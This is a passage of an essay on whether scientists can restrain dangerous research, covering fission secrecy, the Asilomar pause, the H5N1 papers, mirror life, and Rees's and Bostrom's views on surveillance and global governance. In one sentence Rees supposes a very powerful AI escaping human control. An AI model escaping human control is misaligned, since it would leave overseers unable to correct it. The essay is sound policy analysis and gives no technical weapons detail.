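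The state soon took over, first through the bomb project and then by law. Bostrom notes that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless officials declassify it. But the silence was itself a clue for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals no longer carried anything on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

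### The chance that somebody breaks ranks

Szilard's first attempt failed although nearly everyone he approached had agreed. How likely is such a failure? Suppose that n groups could each do the forbidden thing and that each has a probability p of doing it, independently of the others. One group holds back with probability 1 − p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one breaks ranks is

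1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1 percent, which would make every group extremely reliable, the chance of a breach is about 10 percent with 100 groups, 63 percent with 1,000 and nearly 100 percent with 10,000. Each of the 10,000 groups would have to be almost a hundred times more reliable to bring the chance back down to 10 percent. Adding years has the same effect as adding groups. If p is each group's chance of a breach in any one year, 100 groups have a 63 percent chance of at least one breach within ten years.

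Nobody knows p for any real group of scientists, and it surely varies between laboratories. But the formula shows that appeals to conscience, which lower p, have to offset growth in n, and n rises whenever a technique gets cheaper.

Even careful, well-meaning groups can break ranks. Bostrom and two colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when people share the same goals but judge a case differently. For example, several well-meaning laboratories might make the same discovery, which would do harm if published. Each can only estimate the effect of publishing, and publishes if its estimate is positive. The discovery then stays secret only if even the most optimistic laboratory decides against publishing. If the true value of publishing is −1 and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1, a single laboratory would publish by mistake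 about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory does so is 58 percent with five laboratories and 97 percent with twenty.

One remedy is for each laboratory to defer to the judgment of the whole group, as Fermi did when he agreed to go along with the majority at Columbia. It protects against one person's bad judgment but not against a mistake that most of the group shares. (Nor does the curse show that secrecy is right. If publishing would do good, the person who ignores the others does everyone a favour.)

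These figures all assume that groups decide independently, but scientists often don't. They read the same warnings, and many depend on the same few funders. If all groups always decided alike, the chance of a breach among a thousand would be the same as for one group, 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent. For a less extreme case, suppose there is a one in ten chance of a shock, such as a war scare, that gives every group a 1 percent chance of breaking the restraint, and that no group breaks it without the shock. Each group is on average as reliable as before, but the chance of at least one breach among a thousand is now about 10 percent. Breaches would come about ten at a time, but this hardly matters for a secret, because one breach is enough to reveal it.

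Restraint can be harder when its result depends on what other scientists do. If all but one hold back, the one who publishes gets all the credit. Joliot feared that he would hold back and someone else would publish.

### The pause on gene splicing, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, though few laboratories could do it yet. Some researchers worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, and the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already put off one of his experiments for that reason. In April 1974 Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, but did not ask them to stop other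 work.

Their letter appeared in *Science* that July. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this is hard to prove. The claim is plausible for university scientists, because anyone who cheated would have had to hide results that might have made them famous. It is less plausible for scientists who never meant to publish. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat at about this time, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons.

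Berg's group had asked for a pause only until an international conference could assess the hazards. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The National Library of Medicine puts the attendance at 150 scientists and Time at 134. Lawyers also came, and discussed who would be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. James Watson had signed the letter but now wanted the pause lifted. After some days of argument, the participants agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the hazard. The precautions were secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

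The pause had lasted about seven months. If the rules had stayed voluntary, they might not have lasted much longer, because the work was promising and more laboratories were taking it up. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, had set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in October 1974. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Institutions that took NIH money for such research had to follow them or risk losing it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval and lost NIH grants as a result.

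The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on people who wanted its funding, so private companies could legally ignore them, though most said they would comply. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have bound everyone, but passed none of them. By then biologists were finding that the hazards were smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

Berg and his colleagues solved only the problem of laboratory accidents and left deliberate misuse off the agenda at Asilomar. Rees, who often cites the conference, doubts that scientists could repeat it today.

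### Two papers on bird flu, 2011–2012

The bird flu virus H5N1 seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams with NIH funding made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

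In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts advising the American government, recommended that the journals print the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed the recommendation on as a request because it had no power to enforce it. Only two teams and two journals had to agree, fewer than in any of the other cases. They were reluctantly willing to, provided the government found a way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need for them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in countries where the virus was circulating. The government never set up such a system.

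The request also came very late, after Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop trying to make the virus more transmissible. They meant the pause to last 60 days, but it lasted a year, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and backed publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both papers were out by the end of June. Only the Dutch government used compulsion, requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it.

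Bostrom thinks the attempt at censorship may have been worse than useless, because the quarrel drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He is probably right about the papers. But the quarrel also drew the attention of the people who fund such work, with longer-lasting effects. In March 2012 the American government told its agencies to review the research they funded on a list of dangerous germs. In 2013 it added a special review before funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. In October 2014 it stopped funding work that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, and at the end of 2017 it lifted the halt and had a panel vet such proposals instead. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this type until there was a new policy.

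These rules apply before a project starts, when a scientist has much less to lose than Fouchier had with a finished paper. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, they mostly bind people who want American public money.

### The warning against mirror life, 2024–2026

In December 2024 a group of scientists called for restraint over mirror life, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse this, so immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria might fail to recognize it. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought countermeasures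 were very unlikely to stop it spreading.

The 38 authors included people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had begun as sceptics. They wanted no one to create a mirror organism, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommended that research with that goal not be permitted, and that funders announce they would not pay for it. They also wanted some earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror genome, to be off limits. They suggested that governments consider new laws and perhaps monitor who buys certain mirror-image building blocks. The group asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes, such as longer-lasting drugs.

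Bostrom describes a dilemma that Szilard faced. He could persuade few people of the need for secrecy without explaining why, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea. Adamala and colleagues explained their concerns in full, in the article and in a long technical report. They had less reason to fear doing so, because they judged that mirror life was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major advances. A malicious reader would learn that mirror life was worth pursuing but could not yet make it.

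Scientists had warned of the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, to little effect. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), an article in *The Biologist*, reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) records that Chinese and European public funders also supported early mirror biology. Also in 2019, the charity Open Philanthropy began to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that included the risks of mirror life, Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Esvelt later signed the warning.

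Nobody seems to have refused outright to work on mirror life, but Ireland (2026), in the July magazine article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, wrote that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism. Several American funders have said they will not support such work. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, titled its November 2025 statement "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". At a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar, participants signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

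The disagreement is about how much else to forbid. One disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It would make useful mirror molecules easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. The danger is also partly conjecture. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but there is weaker evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems. Fady wants laboratories to test this, which they could do without making a mirror organism.

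Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that scientists and officials lean towards self-regulation and that many at first feel it may be enough. After she explained scenarios such as the technology spreading through society, or political tensions driving someone to develop a new biological weapon, many of the experts felt that existing controls were not sufficient.

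Official bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In a brief posted by the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared even a narrow moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. An international working group is drafting recommendations for governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Legislators may first need an introduction to the subject, which *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) provides. It puts the possible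 arrival of mirror life ten to thirty years away.

These bodies are less independent of one another than they appear. Some of the people who wrote the warning now work through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop on mirror biology and supplies the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment group. It also helped pay for another workshop, which led to a commentary by its organizers, Gillum and Daemmrich's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. Two of the Carnegie group's four chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the warning. Someone has to organize this work, and these ties don't make the warning wrong, but a mistake in the original analysis could spread widely before anyone caught it.

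### When self-restraint has worked

Bostrom writes that attempts at scientific self-censorship "appear to have been fairly half-hearted and ineffectual." Even if a few editors agreed on standards, a frustrated author could go to a laxer journal or put the paper on a personal web page. He also thinks most scientific communities lack the culture, incentives and security expertise to deal with dangerous information, since they reward people for revealing as much as possible as soon as possible.

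He says "appear" because he can judge only the episodes that became public, and a successful suppression might leave no trace. The fission papers show how this could happen. Because the war ended and the participants talked, outsiders learned what Breit's committee had held back, and Weart was still piecing the story together from private papers more than thirty years later. If a few biologists once privately agreed to abandon a dangerous line of research, and did, no historian would know. This is a reason to be less sure of Bostrom's verdict, but it is hardly evidence for the opposite one.

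Bostrom is also writing about censorship, but in two of the clearer successes researchers temporarily stopped certain experiments, on gene splicing in 1974 and on bird flu in 2012. A pause is easier to keep up than a secret because there is nothing to leak.

The two attempts to restrict publication on fission come close to a controlled comparison, because Szilard was behind both and the schemes were nearly the same. Both promised that authors would keep credit for their discoveries. But by the summer of 1940, war had given physicists a reason to comply that they had not felt in the spring of 1939. The 1940 request also came from a committee of the National Research Council and went to journal editors, through whom almost every American paper had to pass. French physicists also stopped publishing on fission once their country was at war.

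The 1974 moratorium resembled Breit's scheme in several ways, though no war motivated it. Few laboratories had to agree, and the request came from respected people in the field. It was narrow and temporary, so nobody had to give up a career. Then, before scientists lost patience, the NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. The flu researchers' pause had most of these features, and it also held. The attempt to censor their papers involved very few people too, but it came after the work was finished and widely known, when withholding the details would have hurt the researchers most and protected the public least.

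Mirror life has some of the same advantages. Researchers have no finished result to give up, and funders can refuse a project years before it becomes dangerous. No group can make a mirror organism yet, but the UN's advisers, whom Ireland quotes, expect that continued progress could cut the cost and increase "the range of actors" who might try. Restraint would then have to last indefinitely, whereas the 1974 pause lasted seven months and the 2012 pause lasted a year. If 100 groups could do it and each independently had one chance in a thousand of trying each year, the chance that at least one would try within thirty years would be 95 percent. Lowering that chance would require either more reliable scientists or fewer capable groups. Adamala and colleagues asked for monitoring and laws that would put expensive obstacles in the way of those who ignored the appeal.

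## Martin Rees since 2003: scientists' duties and the limits of enforcement

Rees asks a lot of scientists but does not think their restraint would be enough. He doubts that they could agree on a worldwide pause today, or that governments could enforce one, and he dislikes the kind of surveillance that might catch people who ignored a pause. He has made these points since 2003 in books and lectures that often share whole sentences, which makes changes in his emphasis fairly easy to see.

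### What scientists owe the public

In an interview with Vision, *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that his 2003 book grew out of talks on scientific responsibility he had given to students and other groups for many years. He listed scientists' duties most clearly in *Dark Material*, a 2006 lecture in memory of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. He said scientists should forgo experiments that are themselves risky or unethical. They should also encourage good uses of their ideas, resist dangerous uses "so far as they can", and alert the public to hazards to health or the environment.

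Rees compared scientists with parents. We think less of parents who don't care what becomes of their adult children, even though they can no longer do much about it. Scientists also have little control over what becomes of their ideas, so most of their duties are to care and speak up. But the comparison exaggerates what one discoverer can prevent. Two teams found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other in 1939, so neither team alone could have kept the discovery from the world.

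Rotblat had favoured an oath in which scientists would pledge to use their talents for human benefit. Rees mentioned the idea only in passing. He left open whether the oath would mean much in practice, though he had no doubt that scientists carry a responsibility of their own. He did not explain his doubt, but perhaps he saw that such a general pledge would rule out very little, since nearly every scientist can think of some benefit from their work.

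Rees had made the first duty stricter by the time he published *On the Future* (2018; paperback 2021), where he wrote that scientists should avoid experiments with "even the tiniest risk of leading to catastrophe". He can hardly have meant this literally. When powerful new particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven in the United States and at CERN in Geneva, some physicists wondered whether the collisions might create a black hole, crush the Earth into a hyperdense ball or tear the fabric of space. Rees was among those who replied that cosmic rays collide at much higher energies all over the galaxy without doing such damage. This was good evidence, but he admitted that he would feel uncomfortable assuring a congressional committee that the chance of his being wrong was below one in a billion.

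Such small probabilities matter because everyone alive is at stake. A one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people means an average of 800 deaths, and a one in a billion chance means eight. Rees thought the public might reasonably insist on a risk as low as one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, before letting physicists run experiments to satisfy their curiosity. But he did not call for the accelerators to stay shut.

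Biologists seldom have anything like cosmic rays to check their work against. Rees mentions a team in Edmonton, Alberta, that reported in 2018 having made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which implied that somebody could make smallpox the same way. Some critics thought the work unjustified because the world already had a safe smallpox vaccine. Others thought the team should not have published, whatever the merits of the research. Rees reports both complaints and backs neither. A virologist who accepts the duty to forgo risky experiments still has to decide which experiments those are, and the horsepox team presumably thought theirs was worth doing.

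Rees also said in 2006 that scientists should not be the only people choosing how to apply science, and in 2018 that they have "no distinct credentials outside their specialism". This objection to self-regulation would hold even if scientists could make their colleagues follow the rules.

### Rotblat, who left the bomb project

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to England as a refugee and lost his wife to the Nazis. He joined the British group at Los Alamos only to make sure that Hitler did not get the bomb first. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had said as early as March 1944 that its main purpose was "to subdue the Russians". Rotblat left once a German bomb was no longer a credible risk, and according to Rees he was the only scientist who did.

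There is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the project. Rees cares more about what Rotblat did over the next sixty years. In 1955 Rotblat encouraged the philosopher Bertrand Russell to write a manifesto on the nuclear danger, which Albert Einstein signed a week before his death. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists could talk when their governments had few formal channels. Rees thinks these contacts made it easier to agree on the partial test ban treaty of 1963 and a later treaty limiting missile defences.

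*On the Future* groups Rotblat with Hans Bethe, Rudolf Peierls and John Simpson, three scientists who worked on the bomb until the end of the war. Rees praises all four equally as citizens who tried to control the power they had helped unleash, and in that book he makes no distinction for Rotblat, the only one who left the project. His model scientist is more a campaigner than someone who refuses to take part. This fits his cool response to the oath, because a laboratory can replace a scientist who refuses, whereas a good campaigner may change what a government does.

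It also fits his account of arms races. In 2006 he quoted Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, who said that ideas for new weapons came from scientists and technologists "merely doing what they saw to be their job". Rees thought that politicians made the decisions, but that the people who developed the weapons had to share the blame.

By 2018 Rees was asking the most of academics and self-employed entrepreneurs, because they can speak more freely than people who work for a government or a large company. In the introduction to his 2022 book, *If Science is to Save Us*, he puts even more weight on publicity. He tells scientists to work with campaigning groups, write for the public and recruit charismatic allies, because politicians rarely act on distant dangers unless voters clamour for it. He also wants scientists to help governments tell serious threats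 from science fiction.

Campaigns like Rotblat's aimed to persuade governments, which could sign treaties and mostly keep them. In 2018 Rees described his "worst nightmare" as an unbalanced loner with biological training who thinks there are too many people on the planet and doesn't care who dies. He considers governments and terrorists with definite aims less likely to release a germ, because they could not predict or control where it would spread. That unpredictability would not deter the loner, and Pugwash's disapproval probably would not either.

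### Why Rees would not slow science down

Rees (2003) titled one chapter of *Our final hour*, the American edition of his book, "Slowing science down?" Doubt about slowing science is justified because it is hard to foresee where research will lead.

In 2006 Rees was blunter, and called it naive to hold back science for fear of where it might lead. He argued that most discoveries have both good and bad uses, and that even nuclear physics has saved more people through medicine than nuclear weapons have killed. He also pointed out that early steam boilers killed hundreds of people and that pioneering operations were often fatal. But he acknowledged that these last examples were weak, because even the worst boiler explosion harms only people nearby, whereas some modern experiments could have global effects if they went wrong. He therefore opposed only a blanket ban on risky work, and expected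 scientists to find more and more "doors that we could open but which are best left closed".

In 2006 Rees had mainly argued that a general halt would be a mistake. By 2018, in *On the Future*, he was also arguing that it was impossible. He wrote that it was "not feasible" to control the rate of advance or to give up hazardous developments completely unless a single organization controlled the funding, which he thought completely unrealistic in a world where companies, charities and many governments all pay for research. A narrow ban avoids much of the first objection because it leaves most useful work alone, but somebody still has to enforce it everywhere. Mirror life comes closer than most fields to meeting his condition of single control over funding, since several funders who might have paid for it have refused.

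Rees does hope to influence the order in which technologies are invented. If a very powerful AI escaped human control, he wrote, it would be too late to control anything else, but a capable AI that stayed under control might help to reduce the risks from biotechnology. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Rees expects regulation to supply "little more than a 'nudge'", but he still asks scientists to promote responsible innovation.

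### Drug laws and tax laws

In 2006, Rees said that a voluntary moratorium would be harder to achieve than in the 1970s, because there were far more scientists and commercial pressure had made them more competitive. In *Existential Risks*, a 2014 paper for a conference of the Pontifical Academies, he thought it "far less likely" that scientists could repeat the self-regulation of the Asilomar period. He feared that, whatever the rules, "anything that can be done will be done, somewhere", and compared the problem to the failure to enforce drug laws.

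He soon added tax laws. The pair appears in *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, his lecture at Bath, probably in February 2017, and in *On the Future* the next year. He used it again in April 2019, in a lecture printed as *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2019). There he recalled that atomic bombs need large plants, which governments can regulate, whereas some people now practise biotechnology as a hobby. He expected governments to take a stringent attitude to biotechnology and even to restrain some experiments, but he doubted whether they could do so everywhere.

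Rees treats the comparisons with drug laws and tax laws as one, but these laws fail for different reasons. Most governments want to stop the drug trade but cannot find all the people in it, who work secretly in small groups. Tax laws fail partly because some governments gain by attracting other countries' money. If dangerous biology resembles the drug trade, the remedy is better policing within countries. If it resembles tax avoidance, states need a way to bind those that would rather host the work. Rees's 2006 remark about researchers moving to more permissive countries describes this second problem. Bostrom later proposed a separate remedy for each problem.

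The drug comparison overstates how hard enforcement would be, because millions of people will pay well for drugs, which keeps new dealers coming, while hardly anyone wants to buy a plague. But it also understates the danger of weak enforcement, since a country can survive if its police miss much of the cocaine but might not survive a similar failure to stop plagues.

### Privacy, security and freedom

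Rees seems to have been most willing to accept surveillance in 2003. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, Turney (2003) wrote that the book urged readers to reduce the gap between rich and poor and to prepare to tolerate surveillance of a kind that only police states had imposed. Turney found little else in it that offered a solution. Rees was not demanding surveillance, but he went further than he would in 2006, when he thought it would be hard to eliminate the risk "even with very intrusive surveillance".

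The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had worried that mood-altering drugs would make human nature less varied and everyone placid. In his 2006 lecture, Rees worried instead that human nature would stay as varied as ever, including a disaffected few, while their technical powers grew. He asked whether civilization could protect itself without sacrificing diversity and individualism, but did not answer the question.

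In 2006 Rees rejected surveillance because he doubted it would work. By 2014 he allowed that a universal system might work, but he still disliked it. He told the Pontifical Academies conference that some risks of biological error or terror would remain unless people accepted measures that were "themselves unpalatable, such as intrusive universal surveillance". This position is harder to defend, because anyone who rejects a remedy that works has to explain why the deaths it would have prevented are worth accepting.

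At Bath, Rees predicted a growing "tension between freedom, privacy and security", and he has repeated the phrase with small changes ever since. If the police watched everyone who keeps gene-editing equipment at home, for example, other people would be safer but the hobbyists would have less privacy. Some hobbyists would also give up lawful experiments because they disliked being watched, which would be a loss of freedom even if the police never charged anyone.

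In *On the Future*, Rees predicts that society will most likely shift towards more intrusion and less privacy. He expects "surprisingly little resistance", because people already post intimate details on Facebook and put up with security cameras. This is a forecast, not a recommendation. His evidence is rather thin, since people choose what they post, and they may accept cameras in the street without wanting them at home, where the dangerous biology might happen.

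Rees worries about companies as well as the police. In the same book he objects that internet companies hold records of people's movements, health and spending, and that some employers can now monitor workers more closely than the most autocratic bosses of the past could. He expects passwords, guards and airport searches to become more of a nuisance, and finds it depressing how much of the economy exists because people cannot trust each other. In the preface he added in 2021, he still asks whether nations can sustain "effective but non-repressive governance" against small groups with advanced technical skills.

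### What international bodies could do

Rees wrote in 2018 that nations might need to give up more sovereignty to new organizations along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization. He noted that international bodies already regulate air travel and allocate radio frequencies. He wanted new ones to plan energy, share water and ensure the responsible use of AI and space technology, while remaining accountable to governments.

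In September 2018, an interviewer put the question to Rees directly in Carnegie Council's *On the Future*. Rees agreed that health, energy and water might need such authorities, and that climate rules would have to be enforced globally. But he said biotechnology worried him most, and he doubted that anyone could enforce the rules there. His later books do not settle the matter. In the 2021 preface he asks whether nations will have to yield more sovereignty, and in the 2022 book he asks to what extent, but this difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

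The two agencies Rees names do different work. Atomic energy inspectors visit nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, but by his own account biotechnology has no such plants to visit. The health agency depends largely on what its members report. Rees wrote that whether a pandemic spreads worldwide may depend on how quickly a Vietnamese poultry farmer can report a strange sickness. Quick reporting would limit the damage from a germ whether it came from a chicken or a laboratory, but it would not stop anyone from making one. The bodies he proposes would mostly help with dangers that states create or can see, and would do much less about a person acting alone.

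### Living with the risk that remains

Rees recommends measures that he expects to fall short. This position is defensible if the remaining danger is bad but limited, and in 2014 he said that it was. He thought engineered diseases and similar disasters could be catastrophic setbacks but "wouldn't wipe us all out". If a society would recover from a disaster, it may reasonably refuse to prevent it by watching everybody all the time, much as it accepts some murders rather than putting a policeman in every home.

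Measures that reduce a risk without eliminating it can also be worthwhile. The 2021 preface cites a cost for covid-19 of more than $20 trillion over five years and suggests that the world spend several hundred billion dollars preparing for such risks. Spending $400 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such loss by two percentage points.

Events since 2003 give some support to the calmer view. That year Rees estimated a 50 percent chance that biological error or terror would kill a million people by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took up his bet on it. Unless covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, which investigators have not settled, Rees was too pessimistic. He also wrote in 2018 that social order in wealthy countries would break down as soon as hospitals overflowed, but when hospitals overflowed in several of them in 2020, order largely held.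 However, covid kills a small fraction of the people it infects, while the worst weapon Rees could imagine would be highly lethal and spread like the common cold. He warned that rare extreme events account for most of the danger in such matters.

In his 2006 lecture, Rees gave another argument for continuing with imperfect measures. Some people, he said, will give up and say that anything possible will be done "somewhere, sometime", regardless of the law. He called this exceedingly dangerous, "whether this idea is true or false", because it leads to despair and discourages people from trying to make the world safer. The warning is worth taking seriously because a scientist who believes that somebody will do an experiment anyway has a ready excuse for doing it first, and if enough scientists reason this way, they make the belief come true.

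Yet by 2014 Rees feared that the idea was true, and in 2017 and 2018 he stated it himself, writing, "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." This is almost the sentence he had warned against, but it doesn't strictly contradict his earlier position, because he never said in 2006 that the idea was false, and because the timing matters a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 groups could each release a dangerous germ, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The average wait for the first release is about ten years. If law and conscience halve both the number of groups and the chance for each, the average wait is about forty years. Somebody still releases a germ in the end, but the delay might be long enough to develop much better vaccines.

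This defence works only if the delay leads to real protection and the first release is survivable. Rees's other premises make both uncertain. He believes that one person will be able to cause a global disaster, that every country will always have a few people willing to try, and that ordinary enforcement will not reach them all. He also wrote, in 2014 and 2018, that there are "zero grounds for confidence" that humanity would survive the most dangerous inventions still to come. Narrowing the gap between rich and poor, which he has urged since 2003, might reduce how many people have a grievance, but it would not address the motives of someone who thinks there are too many humans on the planet.

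The comparison with insurance starts to favour surveillance if the worst case is extinction. Rees cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that killing everyone might be incomparably worse than killing 90 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Rees does not fully endorse this view and gives some objections to it in *On the Future*. But anyone who accepts it will find it hard to call any precaution against extinction excessive, and may see the loss of privacy as justified on the same grounds.

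So Rees's middle position is coherent for disasters like a severe pandemic but unresolved for anything much worse. He never says how likely or how deadly a threat would have to be before he would accept the surveillance he finds unpalatable. His example of where the line might lie comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined children designing new organisms as casually as Dyson's generation had played with chemistry sets. If that happened, Rees said in 2014, our ecology and even our species "surely would not long survive unscathed". In 2018 he changed "surely would" to "might". Because he treated the prospect as science fiction, he could leave open whether he would accept the surveillance, whereas Bostrom asks what the world would have to do if something like it came true.

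## Nick Bostrom in 2019: surveillance of individuals and governance of states

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most of the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so humanity's present strategy, as he sees it, is to hope that the urn contains no black ones.

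Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the world's population. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and the world made up most of the loss within a few years.

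Bostrom also mentions a version in which the catastrophe is human extinction or something comparable. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. His threshold is a kind of answer to the question Rees left open, though he offers no evidence that most people would agree with it.

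Bostrom calls the present state of the world the semi-anarchic default condition, and it has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly condemns, such as murder. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, so nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many want money, power or comfort, while a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

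The word "unless" makes the hypothesis a conditional claim rather than a prediction of doom. A civilization that changed these features enough could survive a black ball. A period of vulnerability might also end if somebody invented an affordable defence.

### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard discovers the glass-and-battery bomb in the 1930s. Several groups then try to contain the discovery, each more forcefully than the last.

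Szilard first asks the fellow physicists most likely to stumble on the idea not to publish anything that leads towards it. Even if they all agreed, which the real physicists did not, physics would keep advancing, and soon any inventive science student could work out the secret.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard and Einstein warn President Roosevelt, as they really did, and the government bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Officials can't explain the ban in public without revealing the secret. They close the university physics departments, and the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess right and tell their colleagues to show off what they know. Someone else publishes the secret because he thinks the ban is wrong. Even if no American ever revealed it, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.

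In Bostrom's scenario, once nuclear explosions have hit a few cities, governments have enough public support to try to remove the materials. They cannot abolish metal, but they ban glass production and seize windows and batteries. Pieces of glass remain scattered everywhere, and some people have hidden their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many more cities.

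That leaves enforcement to the police, who pay informers, raid homes and monitor communications continuously, and who may execute on the spot anyone they catch with forbidden materials. By the end, people have abandoned the cities and live without electricity or glass. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, even from scrap. If civilization ever recovered, people would still remember how to make one.

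The story gives strong reasons to think that persuasion, a research ban and confiscation would each fail against such a weapon. It is much weaker evidence that surveillance would succeed, because the police start too late to save the cities. Because the bomb is imaginary, the story also cannot show that biology, or any other science, contains something comparable. It does show that policy had little to do with the real outcome. Physics made a bomb hard to build, and nobody knew how hard it would be when Szilard first thought of a chain reaction.

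### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classes the easy bomb as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to devastate civilization. He describes three other types, in which people with ordinary motives do the damage.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate the world and an incentive to use them. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to have enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to retaliate, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If somebody had invented an easy way to track submarines, and missile launches had been very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have suffered fairly little damage. Each government, knowing that the other knew this,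 might have attacked only because it feared being struck first.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage because they have an incentive to. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world is heading for a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3, a rise that no single driver or farmer could cause.

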